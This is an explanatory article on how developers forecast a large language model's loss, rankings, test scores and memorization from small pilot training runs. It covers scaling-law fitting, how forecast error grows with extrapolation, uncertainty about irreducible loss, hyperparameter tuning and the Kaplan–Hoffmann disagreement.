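# Forecasting the properties of large AI models from small training runs: how reliability depends on the compute spent

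## What is a pilot run, and what can it be used to forecast?

A pilot run is a small training run that a developer uses to forecast something about a run that takes more compute. The larger run is called the final run, and it produces the target model. The practice is best documented for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Developers use pilots to estimate how well the target model will predict text, to choose between datasets or designs, to guess its test scores, and to find out which passages of its training text it will be able to recite.

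Engineers run pilots because their computing budget is limited. They often know in advance how many processors they will have and for how long, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. An engineer can put the whole budget into that run and risk picking the wrong size or data, or use part of it for pilots that inform those choices and accept a somewhat smaller final run. Deciding how much to use for pilots is hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier cost studies, reports that experiments, rather than final runs, are the main expense of developing a model.

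### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, one batch of text at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecasts by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

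Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Hyperparameters are settings that the engineer chooses before training starts. Two examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used to compute each update. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

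Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Nearly everyone in this literature estimates it with one formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting operations. To make a prediction for one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is therefore 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the part of the work that grows with the length of the input text, but they make little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's estimate. For Chinchilla the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

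### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to several training runs, that gives loss as a function of size. The most widely used form is the one in Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is not fully predictable. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

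The five constants are fitted to one family of models, which Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, define as a set of models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in the number of parameters and training tokens. When they fitted the formula to different families, all five constants often differed dramatically. A model ladder is a set of models of increasing size, built to one recipe so that a developer can fit a law to them. The recipe can vary the hyperparameters from model to model, because good values change with size. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a ladder in which the peak learning rate falls by nearly half from the smallest model to the largest and the batch size triples.

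Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann data poorly. They refitted the law to 240 runs read off a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss under this law is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. At Chinchilla's size, the two shortfalls shrink to 0.081 and 0.075, and the loss to about 1.97. The smaller model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8%, and the larger one about 14%. The larger run uses 4,900 times as much compute.

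A forecaster first does small training runs, uses the results to estimate the constants in a formula for loss, and then uses the formula to predict the loss at a size that nobody has trained yet.

### Why pilots are cheap

Developers normally train larger models on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and the usual rule of thumb drawn from their work is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

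For the cost of pilots the exact ratio does not matter, so long as it stays the same from one size to the next. If D = kN for some fixed k, then C ≈ 6kN², and compute grows with the square of model size. Halve the model and the run costs a quarter as much. Lourie and colleagues use this to work out how many small runs one run at 1 billion parameters would buy. Here is their comparison, with the tokens and compute filled in for 20 tokens per parameter:

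| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) | Runs for the price of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 21 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 134M | 2.7 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 64 |
| 34M | 670 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,024 |
| 4M | 84 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 65,536 |

(The sizes are rounded. Each unrounded size is double the one before, so the 1B model is exactly 8 times the size of the 134M model, and 8 squared is 64.) A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group can do hundreds of such runs.

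Actual ladders use more compute than the bottom of this table suggests, because forecasters also want pilots that are not too far from the target. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used for their 7-billion-parameter target model and 1.3% of the compute used for their 13-billion-parameter one. The square rule also applies within the ladder, so the four runs at the largest size used more than two thirds of the total, by the 6ND formula.

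### A smaller model, or the target model stopped early

Compute is the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer can reduce it either by training a smaller model to the end or by training the target model only partway. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compare these two kinds of pilot in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*.

The small model is by far the more common choice. It can take very little compute to train, and people can use it afterwards where the large model would need too many resources. But it has fewer parameters than the target, so any forecast has to extrapolate to a larger model.

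A partial run of the target model removes that gap. The term A/Nᵅ in the scaling law is then constant, so the engineer only has to extrapolate along D. If the forecast is favourable, training can continue and the compute isn't wasted. However, Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable estimate of the final loss can take up to 30% of the full run. For the 13-billion-parameter model of Bhagia and colleagues, 30% of the run would have been more than 20 times the compute of their entire ladder. A partial run also can't help the engineer choose the model's size, because the size must be set before the run starts.

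A checkpoint taken after 100 billion tokens of a longer run is generally not equivalent to the final model from a run planned for 100 billion tokens. Under the usual cosine schedule, the learning rate rises to a peak early in training and then declines slowly, typically to a tenth of the peak at the last step. Some of the improvement in loss comes only as the learning rate falls, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a shorter run planned to end at that point. An engineer who treats the two as equivalent will underestimate how well short runs perform.

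One way round this is to hold the learning rate constant until a brief cooldown at the end of the run, when it is lowered. In experiments with a model of 210 million parameters, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports an almost perfect match with the cosine schedule when the cooldown takes up the last 20% of steps. The cooldown can start from any checkpoint saved before it, so one long run can also produce finished models for several shorter training lengths. Suppose a developer wants to train the same model for 1, 2, 5 and 10 units of compute. Separate runs would take 18 units in total, while a single run of 8 units with four cooldowns branching off it would use 11.6, including the cooldowns.

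### Four kinds of forecast

The engineer may want to forecast a number, a ranking, a test score, or a yes-or-no answer for each of many items. A forecast can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another, so each needs its own measure of error.

Forecasts of a number such as the loss are usually judged by relative error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. If the forecast is 2.05 and the model reaches 1.97, the relative error is about 4%. This makes the forecast look better than it is, because most of the loss is irreducible and would be there at any scale. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, only about 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 lies above the irreducible loss, E, so an error of 0.08 is about half of the part that scale can reduce.

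Often the engineer doesn't need the number and only wants to know which of several datasets or designs will perform best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores these forecasts by decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of options in which the option that the pilots favour also wins at the target scale. Its 25 datasets make 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. Engineers can pick the favourite by directly comparing small models of one size, or by fitting a scaling law to each option and comparing the extrapolations.

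A forecast with a small relative error can still pick the wrong dataset, and one with a much larger error can pick the right one. Suppose two datasets lead to large models that score 60 and 61 on some test. Predicting 61 and 60 is off by less than 2% each time but reverses the ranking, while predicting 50 and 51 is off by more than 16% and gets the ranking right. Checking decisions takes a lot of compute, because someone has to train the losing options at full scale too. Magnusson and colleagues did this at 1 billion parameters, with three runs per dataset because the random starting point and the order of the data alone could shift a score (the standard deviation reached 2 percentage points for some datasets). A wrong choice between two near-equal datasets lowers their measure, decision accuracy, as much as a wrong choice between a good dataset and a bad one.

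Test scores need separate treatment because they do not change linearly with loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing. Its score can stay near that level for a while as its loss improves, then climb, then flatten out as it approaches 100%. Bhagia and colleagues therefore forecast the loss on the correct answers first, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. Errors in these forecasts are naturally measured in percentage points, because the same 2-point miss would be a relative error of 8% for a model scoring 25% but 2.5% for a model scoring 80%.

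Finally, there are forecasts of yes or no for each item, and the main case is memorization: for each passage in the training data, will the target model be able to reproduce it word for word? The simplest forecast is to assume that the target model will memorize exactly what the pilot has memorized. An invented example with 1,000 passages shows how to score it:

| | Target model memorizes it | Target model does not | Total |
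|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot memorizes it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Pilot does not | 110 | 790 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of positive forecasts that prove true. The pilot flagged 100 passages, and the target model memorized 90 of them, so precision is 90%. Recall is the share of true cases that the forecast caught, which here is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The pilot classified 880 of the 1,000 passages correctly even though it missed more than half of those the target model memorized. Precision and recall have to be read together, because flagging all 1,000 passages would give perfect recall but a precision of 20%.

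Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Biderman and colleagues imagine an engineer whose data contain some passages, such as personal details, that the model must not be able to recite. A false positive makes the engineer discard a pilot run that was in fact fine, which wastes little compute. After a false negative, the engineer spends the compute for the entire final run and ends up with a model that may leak the passages. The engineer therefore wants high recall and will accept low precision to get it.

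## How is a large model's loss forecast from small runs, and how accurate is the forecast?

Lourie and colleagues forecast the loss of 268-million-parameter models from the losses of much smaller ones, and their experiment illustrates each step of the procedure.

### From ladder to forecast

The developer first chooses which model sizes to train. Lourie and colleagues used seven, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each double the one before, and trained each model on 32 tokens per parameter. They fitted the scaling law only to the four smallest models, up to 34 million parameters, and kept the other three to check the forecast.

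The hyperparameters then need tuning at each model size, because the law should describe the best loss a model of that size can reach, and badly tuned small runs can ruin the fit. The team drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and batch size, and trained more than 800 models at each of the four smallest sizes.

Next, the developer records losses on text that the models did not train on. The team saved each run at eight evenly spaced points and gave every saved copy its own cooldown, so each run provided results for eight training lengths. They kept only the lowest loss for each combination of model size and training length. They also dropped the two shortest lengths, which substantially improved the fit. This left 24 losses from 3,494 training runs.

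A program then searches for the values of E, A, α, B and β that bring the formula closest to those numbers, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. Some researchers, including Hoffmann and colleagues, use a variant called the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight. Choshen and colleagues tried both and found the same trends. To forecast the target model's loss, the developer puts its parameter and token counts into the fitted formula.

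Before relying on the result, the developer should check the law on models larger than any in the fit. Lourie and colleagues used the models of 67 and 134 million parameters to choose between versions of their method, and saved the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. The separation matters because a method that someone picked for doing well at one size will look good at that size. At 268 million parameters, which takes 64 times the compute of the largest fitted size, the typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character. (Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters rather than tokens, so that models with different tokens can be compared.)

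*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and checking the fit's errors for a trend. If the errors (measured loss minus fitted loss) grow steadily more positive as the pilot runs get larger, the real curve is probably flattening sooner than the fitted one, and the forecast loss will be too low.

### Errors across published model families

A developer can't tell from a single careful experiment how accurate forecasts are in general. Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Bloom and GPT-3, and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. In each family they held out the models with the most parameters, fitted a law to the rest, and compared its forecast with the held-out models' actual losses.

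The best relative error they typically obtained was 4%. By comparison, a forecast without extrapolation, which assumes that the target will do no better than the best pilot, missed by 18% on average.

They considered a forecast error of 4% about as low as anyone should expect or need. Loss can differ by up to 4% between models that differ only in their random initialization (a more detailed passage of the paper says 3.5%), and forecasts from small runs can't predict that variation. They also surveyed published experiments that changed one thing about training, and found no widely adopted change that was justified by a difference of less than 4%. Doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered its loss by about 4%, and removing duplicate text from Pythia's training data lowered loss by about 5%. Fixing inconsistent code changed the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia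 model by 40%. Because some effects are this large, even a forecast that is off by 20% can settle some questions.

The standard is loose for large models, though, because most of their loss is irreducible. The measure also doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low.

The largest improvement came from using losses recorded during training as well as at the end, which gives many more measurements for the same compute. Mid-run checkpoints have inflated losses, and Choshen and colleagues call the practice unprincipled, but across the model families they studied, the benefit of the extra measurements outweighed the distortion. Lourie and colleagues remove the distortion with cooldowns, which require some extra training.

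The earliest checkpoints are an exception, because loss early in training often spikes and doesn't yet follow the law. For OPT and Pythia, forecasts based on all checkpoints could miss by more than 15%, and ignoring the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error to between 4% and 10%. That cutoff only makes sense for long runs. A pilot with 134 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter is trained on only 2.7 billion tokens in total, so a developer with small pilots has to discard a fraction of each run instead. Lourie and colleagues discarded the first quarter.

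Larger pilot runs generally improved the forecast, but not always. In the GPT, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error under 10%. In Pythia, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model could make the forecast worse, apparently because that run was unusual. Choshen and colleagues tried to identify such runs in advance by leaving out each size in turn and predicting it from the others. This failed, because in 58% of cases removing the model that was hardest to predict gave a worse forecast of the target than removing any other. They concluded that using more models is better protection, since one unusual run then matters less, and they call five a safe number.

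They advise developers to start from the accuracy they need and the compute they have. If there is enough compute, they recommend training the target model itself for 30% of its run. Otherwise, they recommend training several models of different sizes, as large as the available compute allows even if that means fewer tokens for each, and fitting to all the losses except the earliest. With very little compute, a developer can train a single small model and borrow the constants for model size from another model family. This method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter one, but it was much less accurate for other families.

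### Forecasts made before the outcome

In a retrospective study, the researchers already know the large model's loss and can unintentionally choose a method that happens to fit it. A forecast that a developer writes down beforehand is stronger evidence.

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's engineers fitted a law of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, to smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the final run began, without using its partial results, and measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows the match on a chart, but gives no numerical error. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders can't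 reproduce the forecast.

Marin's *About Delphi* reports a forecast that outsiders can check. Marin is a project that trains language models in public, and Delphi is its suite of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The team published a forecast of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on about 630 billion tokens. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

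The Delphi pilots form an IsoFLOP grid. At each of several compute budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that every run uses the same compute. The developer can then take the loss of the best size at each budget and fit a law that predicts loss from compute alone. Some runs in such a grid are deliberately far from the best size, such as Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens.

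According to Marin, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run. That is close to the ratio between 10²³ FLOP and a pilot budget of 3 × 10²⁰, so the team probably meant how far it extrapolated past the largest pilots. If so, the whole grid, with many runs at each budget, used much more than 1/300 of the final run's compute.

An error of 0.2% is a twentieth of the error that Choshen and colleagues found to be typical at best. One likely reason is that the Delphi team designed its ladder for forecasting, using one rule to set the hyperparameters at every size, whereas the meta-analysis had to use published model families as they were. The result also suggests that initializations differ by at most 4% and that well-tuned runs vary much less, because a forecast this close would have been lucky if they routinely varied by 4%.

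The same team has since made forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. The team announced a forecast loss of 2.252 in advance. The actual loss was reportedly lower, which is a better result but still a forecasting error.

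### Revising the forecast during the final run

Once the final run has started, its own losses can be used to forecast where it will end. Choshen and colleagues could generally estimate the final loss from about a third of the way through. The current loss is too high an estimate, because the loss will keep falling. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) compared using the current loss with extrapolating along a predicted curve, in four sets of runs with varied hyperparameters. Extrapolation had a much smaller average error in three of them. In the fourth, the errors were large for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a very large batch size, whose loss was too noisy to line up with the predicted curve.

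*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) replaces the scaling-law formula with TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts a new training run's loss from a table of past runs. Giving TabPFN the first 20% of each of seven Delphi runs cut its average error on the rest of the loss curve by 56%, although the error did not fall for every run.

They also froze a forecast for a much larger Marin run while it was in progress. The model has about 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. On 25 August 2026, when the run was 3.84% complete, they gave TabPFN four smaller ladder runs and the five losses recorded so far. They then scored its forecasts on the next 14 checkpoints, up to 14.6% of training, against the project's own scaling law, which used only the four ladder runs:

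| Forecast | Information used | Mean absolute error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Ladder and first 3.84% of the run | 0.022 |
| Marin's scaling law | Ladder only | 0.058 |
| TabPFN | Ladder only | 0.079 |

With the same information, the ordinary scaling law did better than TabPFN. The improvement came from the early part of the run. Li and Liu did not test a forecast from those five losses alone, so the ladder may have added little. They also settled the scoring rules after two of the 14 results had arrived. The public log marked the run as crashed at about 15% of training, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

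Their tests on finished runs also suggest that the formula is hard to improve on for the predictions it was designed to make. Using two collections of about 2,500 runs each, they predicted the final losses of models larger than any in the data given to the predictors. The formula's mean errors were 0.021 and 0.026, compared with 0.018 and 0.023 for TabPFN. TabPFN's advantage was much larger where the runs differed in ways that the formula doesn't represent, such as their training data.

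### Why the error grows with distance

If the developer knows the irreducible loss, they can subtract it from each measured loss to get the reducible part, which follows a power law. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the developer can make the forecast by fitting a line to the pilot runs and extending it.

Lourie and colleagues use a standard result about such lines to work out how errors in the pilots carry over. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements:

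ŷ = h₁y₁ + h₂y₂ + … + h_K y_K

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S_uu

- K is the number of pilot sizes, and j is the number of a particular size, counting from the smallest.
- u_j is the logarithm of size j, which can be measured in parameters, tokens or compute.
- y_j is the logarithm of the reducible loss measured at size j, and ŷ is the forecast of the same quantity for the target.
- ū is the average of the u_j, and u* is the logarithm of the target's size.
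- S_uu is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)², which measures how widely the pilots are spread.
- h_j is the leverage of size j, the amount by which the forecast moves when y_j moves by one unit.

One part of h_j is 1/K, because the best line always passes through the average of the K measurements and each measurement contributes 1/K to that average. The other part comes from the slope. A pilot far from the middle of the ladder has more influence on the slope, and the slope matters more when the target is further from the middle.

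Take four sizes equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a target one step beyond, at 5. The average ū is 2.5, and the pilots lie −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from it, so S_uu is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The target is 2.5 from the average. The weight of each pilot is therefore 1/4 plus half its distance from the middle. If one measurement of the reducible loss is 2% too high and the others are exact, the forecast changes as follows:

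| Pilot with the 2% error | Weight | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1/2 | 1% too low |
| Second | 0 | None |
| Third | 1/2 | 1% too high |
| Largest | 1 | 2% too high |

An overestimate at the smallest size lowers the forecast because raising the left end of the line lowers the right end. If all four measurements are 2% too high, the forecast is also 2% too high, since the weights sum to 1. In the worst case, the measurement at the smallest size is 2% too low and those at the two largest sizes are 2% too high, which makes the forecast 4% too high. With independent random errors of about 2% at each size, the forecast is typically off by 2.4%. The unequal weights also affect how many runs should be done at each size.

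The weights grow as the target moves away. If each step doubles both parameters and tokens, and so multiplies compute by four, the same formula gives:

| Steps beyond the largest pilot | Compute relative to the largest pilot | Weights, smallest pilot to largest | Typical error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 256 times | −1.4, −0.3, 0.8, 1.9 | 5.0% |
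| 7 | 16,384 times | −2.3, −0.6, 1.1, 2.8 | 7.7% |

The error grows roughly linearly with the number of steps, and so with the logarithm of compute. It only about triples between 4 times and 16,384 times the compute of the largest pilot. The errors are also percentages of the reducible loss alone. For a model like Chinchilla, whose reducible loss is about 8% of the total, a 7.7% error in the reducible loss changes the forecast of total loss by only 0.6%. This helps explain how developers can extrapolate by factors of 300 or 10,000 and still forecast the loss very closely.

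Errors in the slope behave the same way. Choshen and colleagues used constants borrowed from another model family to forecast the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from one smaller OPT model at a time. The error was 15% when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion, and 37% when it had 8.7 billion.

### When the irreducible loss is unknown

In practice nobody knows the irreducible loss in advance, so the developer has to estimate it from the same pilots, but very different values can fit small models almost equally well. For example, suppose law P is L = 1.80 + 1.50/s^0.30 and law Q is L = 1.60 + 1.695/s^0.253. In both invented laws, s is the model's size relative to the smallest pilot, and the number of training tokens grows in proportion to s.

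| Relative size | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | 3.300 | 3.295 | 0.005 |
| 2 (pilot) | 3.018 | 3.022 | 0.004 |
| 4 (pilot) | 2.790 | 2.794 | 0.004 |
| 8 (pilot) | 2.604 | 2.602 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 2.453 | 2.440 | 0.013 |
| 128 | 2.150 | 2.097 | 0.053 |
| 8,192 | 1.900 | 1.773 | 0.127 |

Law Q has a lower irreducible loss but declines more slowly, so the two laws differ by less than 0.2% at the pilot sizes. A little noise could easily hide that difference, so the pilot runs aren't enough to distinguish the laws. They differ by about 2.5% at size 128 and by nearly 7% at size 8,192.

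Lourie and colleagues saw this in real runs. They fitted several laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the pilot sizes but diverged farther away, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely from sample to sample. The models were thoroughly tuned, and their laws had extrapolated well over a factor of eight in size. Lourie and colleagues warn that, over longer extrapolations, comparing two laws amounts to comparing two unreliable estimates of irreducible loss.

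The problem also arises outside language models. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a ladder of models trained on particle-physics data, with 136 measurements at ten compute budgets. The best fit put the irreducible loss at the lowest value allowed, practically zero, but values up to about 0.2 were also consistent with the data. The paper therefore reports 0.2 as an upper limit rather than a measured value.

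Choshen and colleagues found a related pattern in the constants they fitted to their model families. A and α rise and fall together, as do B and β, and three combinations of the five constants account for 99.49% of the variation. They suggest that the formula may have more constants than it needs. The same pattern would be expected if a change in one constant could be offset by a change in another, as with P and Q. In that case, the individual constants would mean less than the forecasts they jointly produce.

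A developer can avoid the instability by fixing the irreducible loss instead of estimating it. Li and Liu report that the scaling law for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run uses a fixed value of 1.5. Fixing the value makes the fitted curve vary less from sample to sample, but a wrong value biases the forecast, and running more pilots of the same sizes will not reveal the bias.

It does help to have a pilot large enough for the loss curve to have begun flattening towards its limit. According to the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, more than half of the loss is reducible for a 34-million-parameter model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, compared with about a quarter for a run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter. This may partly explain why the Delphi forecast held up so far beyond its pilots, while the much smaller pilots of Lourie and colleagues could not pin down the irreducible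 loss. In the invented example, a single pilot at size 128 would probably distinguish P from Q, but it would take 256 times as much compute as the largest of the four pilots.

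## What makes a loss forecast from small runs go wrong?

If the losses of all the pilot runs are above their best possible values by the same proportion, the forecast is off by only about that proportion. Larger errors arise when the proportion is greater for small pilot runs than for large ones, because the fitted curve then has the wrong slope.

### Poorly tuned small models

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning an accurate forecast needs. They tried 4, 16, 64 or 256 random configurations, each a complete set of hyperparameter values, at each of their four smallest model sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. They fitted a law to the results of each search and checked it against the best models from their entire search, at sizes up to 268 million parameters.

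The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a share p of configurations comes this close, the chance that n random configurations all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the two sizes.

| Configurations per size | Law fitted to the four smallest sizes | Chance that all miss, 4M | Chance that all miss, 134M |
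|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Visible, but extrapolates poorly | 0.5% | Practically 0 |
| 256 | Accurate | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A search with the same number of configurations at every size therefore tends to leave small models further from their best loss. Loss then seems to fall faster with size than it really does, so the forecast is too low. In a very small search, luck also varies so much between sizes that the losses form no curve. Even 64 configurations were too few for a good forecast, probably because 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard, about 20 times the typical error of the team's final forecast.

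Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time. Choosing the best configuration separately for each training length halved the squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced that error by 98%, but a rough law was visible even without doing so. By the square rule for compute, 256 runs at each of the four sizes use about a third as much compute as one run at 1 billion parameters.

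Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) were more pessimistic about small models in an earlier survey, *(Mis)Fitting*. They reviewed 51 papers on scaling laws and fitted many laws of their own to three collections of runs. When they left out models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed greatly. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that others have found laws fitted to such small models unreliable, and argue that poor tuning is the reason.

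That explanation is plausible for the models that Li and colleagues trained themselves. They searched over learning rates but took most other settings from published practice. Their scaling laws were less stable when they picked the best learning rate for each run than when they used one fixed value. They suspect that the best value lay between the ones they tried, and that the size of the gap varied from model to model, which added noise. If so, a coarse search can do more harm than a fixed rule, and a developer who can't run a thorough search should set the learning rate by formula.

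But Lourie and colleagues predicted loss at eight times the largest fitted size, whereas the survey extrapolated the best ratio of tokens to parameters to budgets above 10²² FLOP. The best ratio is much harder to estimate, because loss barely changes near it. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling Chinchilla's parameters and halving its tokens would raise its loss by only about 0.2%. The new experiment therefore shows that well-tuned models under 100 million parameters follow a usable law, but not that a developer can use them to decide how to divide the compute of a very large run.

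A developer can check whether the tuning was thorough enough. Lourie and colleagues found that once a random search gets close to the optimum, the best losses it finds follow a known statistical distribution. If the losses don't fit that distribution, the search probably hasn't gotten close to the optimum.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known failure of extrapolation from small runs concerns the division of compute between parameters and tokens. Both Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the model size N* that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget C, and both described it with a power law:

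N* ∝ Cᵃ

If the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C to the power a, the best number of tokens grows as C to the power 1 − a, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a as 0.88, and Hoffmann and colleagues as about 0.5. Given ten times the compute, a developer would use 7.6 times as many parameters and 1.3 times as many tokens under Kaplan's estimate, or 3.2 times as many of each under Hoffmann's. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

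Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the method one step at a time. After each step they estimated the exponent and extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget:

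| Method | Exponent a | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 | About 3 trillion |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune batch size and learning rate by model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

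(These figures are for one of their two datasets. The other gave similar exponents.)

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count of parameters and compute. In the reproduction of their work, the omission lowered the count by roughly 10% for the largest models and roughly 90% for the smallest. The small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

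Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, so its training would end before the learning rate had risen far. Small models therefore did best when they trained for much longer than they should have needed, to get past the warmup. As a result, the best number of tokens seemed to grow too slowly with compute, and the best number of parameters too quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens for each model equal to its number of parameters.

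Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected another cause, that the learning rate's decay was not matched to the length of each run. Correcting this lowered the exponent only slightly, from 0.602 to 0.571.

The rest of the gap came from tuning. Kaplan's batches contained about 524,000 tokens at every model size, so a small model made only a few hundred updates in training. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and checked the results at 220 million. The best batch size grows roughly as N to the power 2/3, while the best learning rate falls as N to the power −1/3. They also had to change β₂, which controls how long the training algorithm averages over past updates, because its usual value worked badly with small batches.

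Correcting either the long warmup or the untuned settings lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but by very little at the largest. An engineer who tests a setting only on a large model could easily conclude that it is harmless, and then use it in small pilot runs, where it raises the loss much more.

The errors were also hard to see in the loss. In the reproduction of Kaplan's method, the small models' losses were too high and their compute counts were too low. These two errors almost cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the curve of lowest loss against compute nearly matched the corrected curve. A developer could have used the uncorrected curve to forecast loss quite well and still have chosen a model about 40 times too large.

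### How forecast quality changed with cost

Porian and colleagues also measured how the compute spent on pilot runs affected the estimate of the exponent. Using the fully corrected experiment, they refitted the law several times, each time including runs up to a larger budget. The estimate became steadily more accurate and its confidence interval narrower.

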